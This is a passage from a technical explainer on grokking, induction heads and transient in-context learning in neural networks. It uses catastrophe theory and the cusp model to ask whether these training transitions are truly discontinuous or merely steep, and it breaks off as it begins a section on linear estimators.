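# Grokking, induction heads and transient in-context learning: which training transitions are truly discontinuous?

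## Grokking, induction heads and fading in-context learning: what they are

Neural networks usually improve gradually during training, but sometimes a particular ability appears over a short period, or fades after seeming established. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early but only much later begins to answer unseen examples correctly. Induction heads are small copying mechanisms that form inside language models during a brief period near the start of training. In-context learning, the use of examples in the input to solve a task, can disappear if training continues long enough, which researchers call transience. Researchers often describe such changes as phase transitions, a term from physics, though it is an open question how much of the physics applies.

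### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. For an input such as "3 + 5 =" it returns a probability for every possible answer. Training begins with random weights and alters them in small steps. Each step starts from the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct answers a low probability. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, averaged over examples. The training program then computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. For weights θ and loss L, one step of gradient descent is

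θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step.

Most training runs compute the gradient on a small random batch of examples, because using the whole training set at every step would take too much compute. A batch gradient differs from the full gradient by a random amount, and this batch noise keeps moving the weights even where the full gradient is almost zero. Results also depend on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the batches, so careful experimenters repeat a run with several seeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes a related method called the forked run. Experimenters copy a partly trained network, continue training the copies with one factor changed, such as the batch noise, and compare the results. Copies that split early in training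 may settle in different regions of low loss, while those that split late tend to reach solutions connected by a straight path of low loss.

Experimenters hold some examples back from training to test whether a network has learned more than the examples it was trained on. Training loss and accuracy are measured on the examples used for training, and test loss and accuracy on those held back. Loss and accuracy can change very differently during the same run, because an answer counts as correct for accuracy only when it has the highest probability. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a network whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example. The loss falls from about 4.6 to 0.8, but accuracy can stay at zero if some wrong answer keeps a slightly higher probability each time.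 A small further rise in the probability of the correct answer then takes accuracy from zero to 100%, so the accuracy plot shows a jump even though the probability rose smoothly.

Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero at each step. In plain gradient descent, weight decay of strength λ changes the step to θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + λθ), which is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², to the loss. Many experiments on grokking use AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight according to its recent gradients but applies weight decay outside the rescaling, so the equivalence is no longer exact. Weight decay matters most once a network fits its training data. The gradient of the training loss is then close to zero, but the pull towards zero remains, so the weights can keep moving among solutions that fit the training data about equally well but differ on unseen inputs.

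### Transformers and circuits

Researchers have seen these changes mostly in transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single symbols, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. A standard layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence, and a small conventional network, which works on each position separately. Each head and network adds its output to the vector at each position, so later layers receive the sum of everything earlier layers added. After the last layer, the transformer converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

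An attention head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for every position it can draw on. It scores each key by its inner product with the query and converts the scores into positive shares that sum to one. Its output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its share and then by a final weight matrix. When most of the share falls on one position, the head "attends to" that position.

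A circuit is a set of such components and their connections that together produce a particular behaviour. The concept lets researchers date a mechanism's formation separately from the improvement in the behaviour it supports. As Barez and colleagues point out, the two need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt.

### Learning in context and learning in weights

In-context learning means using examples in the input, without any change to the model's weights. For example, given the input "dax: 7, wug: 2, dax:", a capable language model continues with 7. The words are invented, so the model cannot have learned the pairing from its training text. In-weights learning means relying on associations that training stored in the weights. A model must do this to complete "The capital of France is", because the input doesn't contain the answer.

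In-context learning and recall of stored information are harder to separate than the examples suggest. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, note that in-context learning can depend partly on stored information, and that apparent recall can come from simple copying out of the context. Researchers also measure in-context learning in different ways. Some test whether a model can do a specific task from a few worked examples. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measure how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near its start. They chose this measure because it does not depend on the choice of a task, but they concede that it does not isolate any specific behaviour. Research on induction heads in language models relies mainly on this broad measure, while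 research on transience relies mainly on narrow tests of single tasks, so the two use "in-context learning" for somewhat different quantities.

### Grokking

Researchers first saw grokking in networks trained on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders. Modulo 5, for instance, 3 + 4 equals 2, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Zhao uses this example to show that fitting the training data doesn't establish whether a network has learned the rule. A network with zero training loss on 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2 may have stored three separate facts, which don't help it answer 2 + 4, or it may have learned addition modulo 5, in which case it answers 1.

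Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small two-layer transformers on tables of this kind in *Grokking*, the paper that named the effect. The operations included modular addition, subtraction and division, mostly modulo 97. Each number appeared as an abstract symbol that carried no information about size or order, so the network could learn about it only from the equations containing it. They trained on a random part of each table and tested on the rest, a task they compare to solving a Sudoku.

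The best-known curve from Power and colleagues comes from division modulo 97, with half of the table in the training set. Training accuracy is close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely rises until about step 100,000 and takes close to a million steps to reach the same level. Test loss climbs from roughly step 100 to step 100,000 before it starts to fall, so the run would have looked like plain overfitting if stopped at any point in that stretch. Power and colleagues left weight decay out of this run to show how late the improvement can come. Most of their other runs included it, and it reduced the amount of data a network needed more than any other measure they tried.

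Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) later made addition modulo 113 a standard case with *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, using weight decay and the full training set at every step. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low before rising to near 100% after around 10,000 passes through the data.

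Zhao would reserve the word grokking for cases where a model fits its training data first and generalises only after a long interval of poor test accuracy. The term would not cover a late improvement in test accuracy that accompanies a late improvement in training accuracy.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Given a sequence A B … A, it raises the probability of B. Olsson and colleagues give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where an induction head makes "sat on the mat" a more likely continuation.

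In ordinary transformers, the head cannot do this alone. An attention head in an earlier layer first adds information about the previous token to each position, so the vector at "sat" also records that "cat" came before it. When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head's query matches this added information, and the head attends to "sat" and copies it into the prediction. The circuit therefore needs two layers of attention, and Olsson and colleagues found it in two-layer models but not in one-layer ones. Because the circuit applies a general rule rather than a table of common phrases, they define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where familiarity with the language does not help. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise that following token's probability.

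The formation of these heads is easy to miss on a plot of ordinary training loss, where it causes only a small bump in a falling curve. The change is clear in the in-context learning score, which Olsson and colleagues compute as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. A more negative score means the model gains more from the additional context. The score changes little at first, drops steeply within a short window and then stays roughly level. Barez and colleagues put this window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens for the models in the original research. Induction heads appear in the same window.

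### Transience

Singh and colleagues (2023) asked whether in-context learning lasts once a network has it. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight images belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could find the label in the context. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the pairings in its weights. Either strategy solves the training task completely.

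Separate tests then show which strategy the network is using. To test in-context learning, the experimenters randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two classes in each sequence, so the stored pairings don't help and a network that ignores the context scores 50%. To test in-weights learning, they removed every image of the class being tested from the context, so the network can rely only on the stored pairings.

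In-context accuracy rises from chance to a peak and then declines during training. In-weights accuracy rises slowly over the same period, and the training loss keeps falling, so the decline isn't visible in the training curve. Chan and colleagues had earlier seen no decline in the same setting because they stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak. Most of the newer runs went on for up to 50 million. Singh and colleagues call the effect in a sense the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from the more general solution to the less general one.

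Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) corrected part of this account in a smaller reproduction, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They found that pure recall from the weights hardly appears in their two-layer networks. In-context learning instead gives way to a hybrid strategy, in which the network uses a stored pairing but needs the correct label to be present somewhere in the context.

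### Why the name "phase transition" matters

All three changes look sudden when plotted against training time, and researchers have used the language of phases for each. Nanda and colleagues discuss grokking among "phase transitions", although they found that the mechanism behind it builds up gradually. Olsson and colleagues call the formation of induction heads a "phase change". The 2025 paper on transience also uses that phrase, for the first appearance of the circuit.

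Grokking looks sudden partly because plots often show training time on a logarithmic scale, as the delay spans several orders of magnitude. In the division experiment, the climb from near chance to near perfect accuracy occupies the last of six powers of ten, so it looks narrow on such a plot but takes up about nine tenths of the training steps. In-context learning also fades slowly. In the 2025 experiments, the old and new strategies coexist from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences.

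Researchers also use the term "phase transition" differently. Barez and colleagues apply it to any qualitative shift in a network and expressly do not assume that the shift is discontinuous. Zhao is stricter, writing that in statistical physics a phase transition "is not merely a steep curve" but a change that becomes sharp in an appropriate limit, usually that of a very large system.

The stricter meaning has practical consequences. Pure water can stay liquid some degrees below its freezing point, while ice at the same temperature stays solid, so the state of a sample depends on its past as well as its temperature. Suppose that a network starts to generalise when an experimenter raises weight decay past some value. If a discontinuous threshold of this type separates memorising from generalising, the network may keep generalising after the experimenter restores the old value, and undoing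 the change will take a much larger reduction. Near some thresholds, a system also reacts more and more strongly to small disturbances. A curve that is merely steep implies neither effect, and the old behaviour returns once the experimenter restores the setting and gives the network time to settle.

Researchers cannot distinguish between these possibilities by varying training time, because they cannot run training backwards to see whether the network retraces its path. They can, however, increase or decrease weight decay and the amount of training data.

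Some researchers claim that grokking fits the stronger meaning. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the long delay to this kind of memory. In its account, the network stays in a low-accuracy state until batch noise happens to carry it over a barrier in the loss. Batch noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the modular-addition runs of Nanda and colleagues grokked without it, using the full training set at every step.

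For people who judge whether a model is safe, these transitions matter mainly for forecasting. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, point out that if models acquire capabilities without warning, they may move from one risk class to another before anyone can prepare. Tests on a half-trained model would then offer limited assurance about the finished one. Internal warning signs may exist, but as Barez and colleagues observe, nearly all the demonstrations so far are retrospective. Researchers studied the completed mechanism first and then traced it back through saved copies of the network, which is much easier than predicting a change that has not yet happened. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) cautiously treats the phase transition as a hypothesis that measurements could refute, with a smooth but steep change as the alternative to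 rule out.

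## How to tell a discontinuous transition from a steep change

A discontinuous transition differs from a steep change in how the system responds when its settings change and then change back. René Thom's catastrophe theory, developed in the 1960s, describes these differences for systems that settle at the minimum of some quantity. Its best-known model, the cusp, is simple enough to work through by hand.

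### The cusp model

The cusp model describes the state of a system by a single number x, the order parameter, and has two control parameters, a and b. Each setting of a and b gives a potential,

V(x) = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax,

and x moves downhill on it at a speed equal to the slope:

dx/dt = −V′(x) = a + bx − x³.

The variable x behaves like the position of a ball rolling slowly through a landscape of height V(x). For a neural network, x stands for the weights and V for the training loss plus the weight-decay penalty. The ball rests where the slope is zero, and it returns there after a small push only if the landscape curves upwards at that point, meaning V″(x) = 3x² − b is positive.

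When b = 3 and a is below −2, the potential has a single minimum, at a negative value of x. As a rises past −2, a second minimum forms on the positive side, but x stays in the first because a hump lies between them. The first minimum becomes shallower and vanishes at a = 2, where x³ − 3x − 2 = (x + 1)²(x − 2) = 0. The double root at −1 is where the first minimum merges with the hump, so x leaves −1 and rolls to 2. If a then falls back below 2, x stays in the second minimum until that one vanishes at a = −2, and then drops from 1 to −2.

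With b = −1, the resting points satisfy x³ + x = a. The left side increases with x, so each a has exactly one solution, and x follows the same path whether a rises or falls.

| a | x at b = 3, a rising | x at b = 3, a falling | x at b = −1, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 | −1.21 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 | −0.68 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 1.21 |

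*Cusp Catastrophe Regression and Its Application in Public Health and Behavioral Research* (Chen and Chen, 2017) uses the sign of 27a² − 4b³ to count the resting points. There is one if the value is positive and three if it is negative, with the middle one unstable. When b = 3, the sign changes at a = ±2. When b is negative, the value is positive for every a, so two stable states never coexist.

In his textbook *Complex Systems Research in Psychology*, van der Maas describes a physical version that uses a business card. Squeezing the card from top to bottom corresponds to raising b, and pushing it sideways corresponds to changing a. Without the squeeze, the card returns to the middle when the sideways push ends. A squeezed card snaps to one side and stays there, so its position depends on earlier pushes.

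### The catastrophe flags

Experimenters who don't know the potential can still look for the signs a cusp leaves in measurements. *Stagewise Cognitive Development* (van der Maas and Molenaar, 1992) took eight such signs, the "catastrophe flags", from Gilmore's *Catastrophe Theory for Scientists and Engineers* (1981) to test Jean Piaget's claim that children's thinking develops in stages. Its main case was conservation, the understanding that a ball of clay weighs the same after someone rolls it into a sausage. Children might acquire this understanding in a true jump or merely learn it fast.

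Five flags belong to the region with two stable states, which at b = 3 means a between −2 and 2:

- Bimodality: settled values cluster in two groups, for example around −1.73 and 1.73 at a = 0.
- Inaccessible middle: no value of a makes x settle between −1 and 1.
- Sudden jump: a tiny increase in a past 2 moves x by 3.
- Hysteresis: x jumps up at a = 2 and down at a = −2.
- Divergence: nearly identical paths through the control parameters end far apart. Suppose b rises slowly from −1 to 3 in two systems, one with a = 0.01 and the other with a = −0.01. They start at x = 0.01 and x = −0.01 and end near 1.73 and −1.73.

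The remaining flags can appear before the system enters this region, and all of them arise because V″ shrinks as the minimum flattens. After a small push, x returns to the minimum in a time of about 1/V″. On the lower branch at b = 3, this time grows from 0.17 at a = 0 to 0.86 at a = 1.9 and 2.8 at a = 1.99. This growth is called critical slowing. Under weak random disturbance of fixed strength, the variance of x also grows in proportion to 1/V″, which is the flag of anomalous variance. The last flag, "divergence of linear response", is growth in the shift of x per unit change in a, which for small changes also equals 1/V″.

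The word "divergence" has two meanings in the list. "Divergence of linear response" means that a system's reaction to small disturbances grows without limit near a threshold, which physicists call a diverging susceptibility. "Divergence" on its own refers to how two paths separate and where they end. An experimenter would look for diverging susceptibility by nudging one system repeatedly, and for divergence by taking two similar systems along neighbouring paths.

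Some flags are stronger evidence than others. A sudden jump is weak evidence by itself, since a smooth process can also accelerate. Bimodality is weak evidence too, because a fast smooth change leaves few cases in the middle at any one time. When Van der Maas and Molenaar reanalysed test scores that Bentler had collected from 560 children aged four to eight, the scores clustered at the low and high ends, but a fast smooth change could also have produced that pattern. Van der Maas's textbook treats bimodality as necessary for a transition but not sufficient. He often looked for it in measures of arithmetic learning, never found anything convincing, and rethought his hypothesis.

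He considers an inaccessible middle together with hysteresis convincing evidence of a discontinuous transition. In one experiment he describes, Dutilh and colleagues rewarded people for keeping their accuracy close to 75% in a fast word-recognition game. The players alternated between guessing quickly and answering slowly rather than settling into a moderately careful way of responding. This suggests that the intermediate state was unstable, even though the average could fall in between.

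Critical slowing, a popular early warning, does not by itself show that a transition is discontinuous. Petraitis and Dudgeon (2015), in *Cusps and Butterflies*, a discussion of catastrophe theory in marine ecology, point out that it also occurs in systems with smooth, threshold-like shifts. For example, the cusp model at b = −0.01 has only one stable state for every a, yet its recovery time at a = 0 is 100.

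Petraitis and Dudgeon also warn that noise can remove hysteresis and divergence from a system with two stable states. At b = 3 and a = 1, for example, x can sit in the shallower minimum at −1.53, separated from the deeper one by a hump of height 0.78. With random disturbances of strength T, the typical wait before x crosses a hump of height ΔV grows roughly as e^(ΔV/T). At T = 0.25 this factor is about 23 for the hump at a = 1 but about 8,100 at a = 0, where the hump is 2.25 high. So x may switch almost anywhere between a = 0 and a = 2, depending on the noise and how long the experimenter waits. Van der Maas and Molenaar call the two extremes the delay convention, in which x stays until its minimum disappears, and the Maxwell convention, in which x always moves to the deepest minimum. Although hysteresis is strong evidence for two stable states, failing to find it is therefore much weaker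 evidence against them.

The flags did not settle whether children develop in stages. Van der Maas now calls it "debatable" whether he proved the stage theory. Children do seem to learn a single conservation task rather suddenly, but they can learn conservation of number and conservation of volume two years apart, which a theory of general stages would not predict.

### First-order, continuous or crossover

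Physicists classify transitions by how the preferred state changes with a control parameter, and the cusp model includes the main cases. At b = 3, the deepest minimum switches from x = −1.73 to x = 1.73 as a passes zero. This is a first-order transition because the preferred state jumps from one minimum to a separate one. A system that remains in the shallower minimum is metastable, and theorists have found metastable states in deep linear networks with weight decay.

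A continuous transition occurs if a stays at exactly zero while b rises through zero. The single minimum at x = 0 splits into two, at √b and −√b. The order parameter moves away from zero without a jump, but the response 1/V″ grows without limit as b approaches zero. If a changes while b is fixed at −1, x moves smoothly and the response never exceeds 1. This is a crossover, and bringing b closer to zero can make it quite steep without turning it into a transition.

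A real system has a finite number of parts, and random disturbances blur the distinction. Suppose N parts act together, so that the total potential is N·V(x). Disturbances of strength 1 then make the system visit each x with a probability proportional to e^(−N·V(x)). Near a = 0 at b = 3, the upper state is more likely than the lower by a factor of about e^(3.46Na). As a rises, the share of time spent in the upper state grows from 10% to 90% over an interval of about 1.27/N, which is 0.13 for 10 parts and 0.0013 for 1,000. The long-run average of x is therefore a smooth function of a at every finite size, even for a first-order transition.

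Measuring at several sizes distinguishes the cases. The table gives N times the variance of x, a standard measure of susceptibility, calculated over a time long enough for the system to visit both states.

| Case | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | Growth with N |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order (a = 0, b = 3) | about 300 | about 30,000 | proportional to N |
| Continuous (a = 0, b = 0) | about 6.8 | about 68 | proportional to √N |
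| Crossover (a = 0, b = −1) | about 1 | about 1 | none |

The square root is specific to this model, and other continuous transitions follow other powers. In a network, "size" could mean the number of units per layer, the number of training examples or, for modular arithmetic, the modulus. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* applies this kind of size comparison to grokking.

### A long delay and a sharp rise with one stable state

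Van der Maas and Molenaar had to deal with a rival explanation of sudden development. Van Geert had modelled spurts in children's language and thinking with variants of the Verhulst equation, which describes growth under limited resources. They found that his equations produce rapid growth but no catastrophe. The simplest equation of this kind is

dx/dt = x(1 − x).

For a network, x could stand for the strength of a generalising mechanism, with 0 meaning absent and 1 meaning complete. Starting from x₀, the solution is

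x(t) = 1/(1 + ((1 − x₀)/x₀)e^(−t)),

so x reaches one half at t = ln((1 − x₀)/x₀). From x₀ = 0.001 this takes 6.9 units of time, and from 0.000001 it takes 13.8. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2 ln 9, or 4.4 units, in both cases. A smaller starting value lengthens the delay but leaves the rise unchanged, so the rise occupies a smaller part of the plot and looks more abrupt.

This system has only one stable state, x = 1. It can also rest at x = 0, but from any small positive value, x grows toward 1. The long flat stretch near zero is a saddle plateau, which the system leaves without noise and without crossing a barrier.

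The equation can also produce a bimodal distribution across runs, even though every run is approaching the same final state. If the runs' starting values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³, they reach one half at times between 6.9 and 27.6. Halfway through that period, only about 21% of the runs are between 10% and 90%. The rest are split about equally between values below 10% and values above 90%, so a histogram of the runs has two peaks.

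The delay in grokking is therefore not evidence of a second stable state. In Power and colleagues' division experiment, the delay was several times shorter than the climb that followed, and the logistic equation can produce that ratio without an especially small starting value. The shape of the curve is consistent with the logistic equation, but that doesn't show that the equation describes grokking.

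Van der Maas's textbook suggests another way to separate the two explanations, which is to hold the control parameter fixed partway through the change. A smooth process then stays at an intermediate value, whereas a discontinuous one continues towards a stable state. An ordinary training run doesn't allow this test because weight decay and the training data are already fixed, so the network keeps changing in either case. Van der Maas and Molenaar faced a similar difficulty with age, which they rejected as a control variable partly because researchers can't reverse it to approach a transition from the other direction.

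### A protocol for neural networks

In *On the Validity of Simulating Stagewise Development by Means of PDP Networks*, Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar applied catastrophe tests to a neural network that learned balance-scale problems, a standard task in research on children's reasoning. The cusp model suggests how to design such a test for grokking.

The experimenter first chooses one control parameter, such as weight decay, and holds the data, learning rate, batch size and optimiser fixed. The learning rate should not shrink to zero during training, because the weights would then stop wherever they happened to be. A suitable order parameter is the average test margin, the score of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong answer, because unlike accuracy it changes whenever the scores do.

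Training at the first setting should continue until accuracy, test loss and the overall size of the weights are all steady, and doubling the training time changes none of them. A flat accuracy curve is not enough, because in grokking test accuracy can stay flat for a long time before it rises.

The experimenter then changes weight decay by a small step and continues training from the existing weights until the network settles again. They repeat this until weight decay is well past the suspected transition, then go back through the same values. If there is hysteresis, the network would settle at different margins for the same weight decay, depending on whether weight decay was rising or falling. Training a fresh network at each value cannot reveal this, because none of those networks was previously trained at a different weight decay. Fresh starts can still usefully show where training ends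 at each value.

An experimenter can test for bistability more directly by taking one network that has memorised the training examples and another that generalises, and training both with the same data and settings. If they remain different however long the training lasts, both states are stable or at least very long-lived. If they end up alike, their earlier difference was temporary. To test whether the middle is inaccessible, the experimenter looks for any value of weight decay at which networks settle at an intermediate margin.

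Repeating the procedure over many seeds shows how the settled values are distributed, and repeating it at several network sizes shows how the transition changes with scale. A loop that persists under longer training and in larger networks would support a first-order transition. If there is no loop but the susceptibility keeps growing with network size, that would point to a continuous transition. If the susceptibility levels off instead, the change is probably a crossover. Experimenters should also reduce the batch noise, ideally by computing gradients on the full training set, before concluding that there is no loop.

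Some researchers fit the cusp equation to data instead of looking for separate flags. *Cusp Catastrophe Polynomial Model* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2014) uses simulations to estimate how many observations a common method, Guastello's polynomial regression, needs to detect a cusp 85% of the time. The number rose from 36 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1 to 293 when it was 4. However, van der Maas criticises this method in his textbook because it treats stable and unstable states alike, so points in the inaccessible middle improve the fit when they should count against it. Cobb's alternative avoids that problem but assumes independent observations, so an experimenter would need separate training runs instead of many checkpoints from one run.

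The cusp equation is also less well justified for networks than the flags are. Catastrophe theory assumes that the system moves downhill on a fixed potential, which is nearly true of plain gradient descent with small steps but not of AdamW. Networks can also have connected regions of equally low loss, whereas the cusp has isolated minima. Hysteresis and bistability are still meaningful in both cases, because an experimenter can measure them without writing down a potential.

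### Slow relaxation and thresholded metrics

A network that has not had time to settle can appear to show hysteresis. Suppose a change in weight decay reduces the generalising mechanism to x = 0.000001. The experimenter then restores the old weight decay, and x grows according to the logistic equation. After 10 units of time x has reached only 2%, so the network seems to have lost the ability permanently, but after 20 units x has reached 99.8%.

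Repeating the sweep at several speeds helps distinguish a real hysteresis loop from lag. In the cusp model at b = −1, changing a by 0.1 per unit of time makes x lag behind its resting point, so x crosses zero at about a = 0.1 on the way up and a = −0.1 on the way down. This gap of 0.2 looks like a hysteresis loop, but sweeping ten times more slowly reduces it to about 0.02. At b = 3 without noise, the loop's width instead approaches 4 as the sweep slows. With noise, a real loop also shrinks as the sweep slows, but usually much more gradually, because the waiting time to cross the hump grows exponentially with the hump's height.

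Psychologists have had to rule out a similar error. Van der Maas describes an experiment by Ploeger and colleagues in which people watched moving lights that can be seen as going either up and down or side to side. The researchers gradually changed the proportions of the display and found that perception switched at different points depending on the direction of the change. But people could simply have been slow to report a switch that always occurred in the middle. The researchers therefore had participants respond only after each trial and varied the length of the trials to find where the switch happened.

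Accuracy can mislead in a different way, by making a smooth rise look like a jump, as in Zhao's example. Suppose the average test margin rises linearly from −1 to 1 as weight decay moves across some range, and the margins of individual examples are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1. Accuracy then climbs from 10% to 90% within 13% of that range, or within 3% if the standard deviation is 0.02. Metrics that require several correct tokens in a row also make gradual improvement look more sudden. If a model gets each of ten tokens right independently with probability 0.8, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At a probability of 0.98, it does so 82% of the time.

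Comparing networks of different sizes does not remove this problem if accuracy is the only measurement. Margins may vary less between examples in larger networks, which would make the accuracy curve steeper even if the average margin changed just as gradually. Accuracy can also exaggerate the gap between the upward and downward directions when the network has not fully settled. If the average margin is −0.05 on the way up and 0.05 on the way down, with a standard deviation of 0.1, accuracy is 31% in one direction and 69% in the other. A plot of the margin would show a gap of only 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and longer training could show whether that gap lasts.

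## Modular addition and linear regression: sudden accuracy over smooth change

Researchers can follow what happens during the delay in grokking most closely in two settings. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out from its weights how it adds. In linear regression, a formula gives the whole course of training. In both settings, the model makes steady progress long before its test accuracy rises, and the delay can occur without a barrier in the loss.

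### How the transformer adds

The transformer adds by rotation. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, adding b to a means starting at a and turning through the angle of b. Going past a full turn has the same effect as taking the remainder after division by 113. The spacing can also be wider, with consecutive numbers k/113 of a full turn apart at frequency k.

For inputs a and b, a modulus P and a frequency k, write w = 2πk/P. The network then works in four steps:

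1. The weights that turn each token into a vector represent a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the small network after them multiply these values and combine the products into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This value reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.
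4. The output weights add up these values over several frequencies to give the score of c.

For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, the angles of 3 and 4 are 216° and 288°, so step 1 gives cosines of −0.81 and 0.31 and sines of −0.59 and −0.95. Step 2 gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81 for the cosine of the sum and (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59 for its sine. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the angle of 2. Step 3 gives the answers 0 to 4 scores of −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the network answers 2.

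With a modulus of 113, a single frequency separates the answers poorly. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is one short of 113. At k = 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores separates it clearly from the correct answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the correct answer would score a total of 5, and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

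The evidence for this mechanism is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increases the loss, while removing everything else lowers it by 70%. Four networks trained from other seeds used the same method with three or four frequencies each. Without those frequencies, their loss was between 6.5 and 11, worse than the 4.7 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

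### Progress before the jump

Once they knew the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues measured how much of it was already present at different points in training. They wrote the network's scores as a sum of waves in a and b, deleted some of the waves, and computed the loss from the rest.

The restricted loss keeps only a constant and the waves at the key frequencies, so it measures how well the circuit would do on its own. The excluded loss, measured on the training examples, deletes only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so deleting a few hardly affects them but removes the answers that come from the circuit. A rise in the excluded loss therefore means the network is relying more on the circuit, even for examples it had memorised.

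| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For about 8,000 steps, the ordinary training and test losses barely change while the circuit grows. Test accuracy stays low in this period because the memorising part of the network still makes large, unhelpful contributions to the scores of unseen sums. Deleting those contributions makes the network generalise earlier. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes the memorising part, and test accuracy jumps.

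Weight decay also seems to drive circuit formation, since the sum of the squared weights falls throughout that phase. In a run without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit did not form. Networks also grokked when weight decay was replaced with dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random neurons during training, but not when it was replaced with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

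The change is smooth mainly before the jump. During cleanup, the squared weights fall much faster than before, and the weights quickly concentrate on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest that such acceleration happens because each part of a circuit is of little use until the other parts exist, so the gradients are weak at first and strengthen together as the parts develop. This is the same kind of feedback as in the logistic equation, which has only one stable state.

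The suddenness does not depend on memorisation. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers and gave it new examples at every step, training and test loss fell together, so there was no grokking. The loss still fell in several abrupt drops, which corresponded to the separate digits of the answer. Limiting the training data to 700 examples produced grokking, as the network fitted those examples first and generalised much later.

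### Predicting the date

Nanda and colleagues concede that they cannot predict when the jump will happen. Their measures change before it, but they have no theory of the critical level a measure must reach for the jump to occur. Five networks that differed only in their random seeds all finished memorising by about step 1,400 but went through circuit formation and cleanup at different times.

They also identified the key frequencies from the finished network, which isn't available during training. Computing the excluded loss separately for all 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest value avoids this problem and gives broadly similar curves, but it still requires knowing which algorithm the network will learn.

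In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) looked for a warning sign that doesn't require this knowledge. They trained small networks on addition modulo 97 and measured synergy, roughly the information that a group of neurons carries jointly but not individually. Networks with weight decay of 0.1 or 2 grokked, and their synergy peaked early in training. Networks with weight decay of 10 or 50 did not grok and had lower synergy. An early peak might therefore indicate whether a network will grok, but not when. Clauw and colleagues say this needs testing on more models. Their evidence for the phase transition in the title consists of curves over training time from separate runs, which cannot reveal hysteresis.

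### A linear model that groks

Grokking can occur even in a model that cannot form a circuit. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained a linear "student" to match a fixed linear "teacher" with d random weights T. Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its correct answer is T·x, the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by the matching teacher weight. The student has its own weights S and learns from N examples by gradient descent on the squared error.

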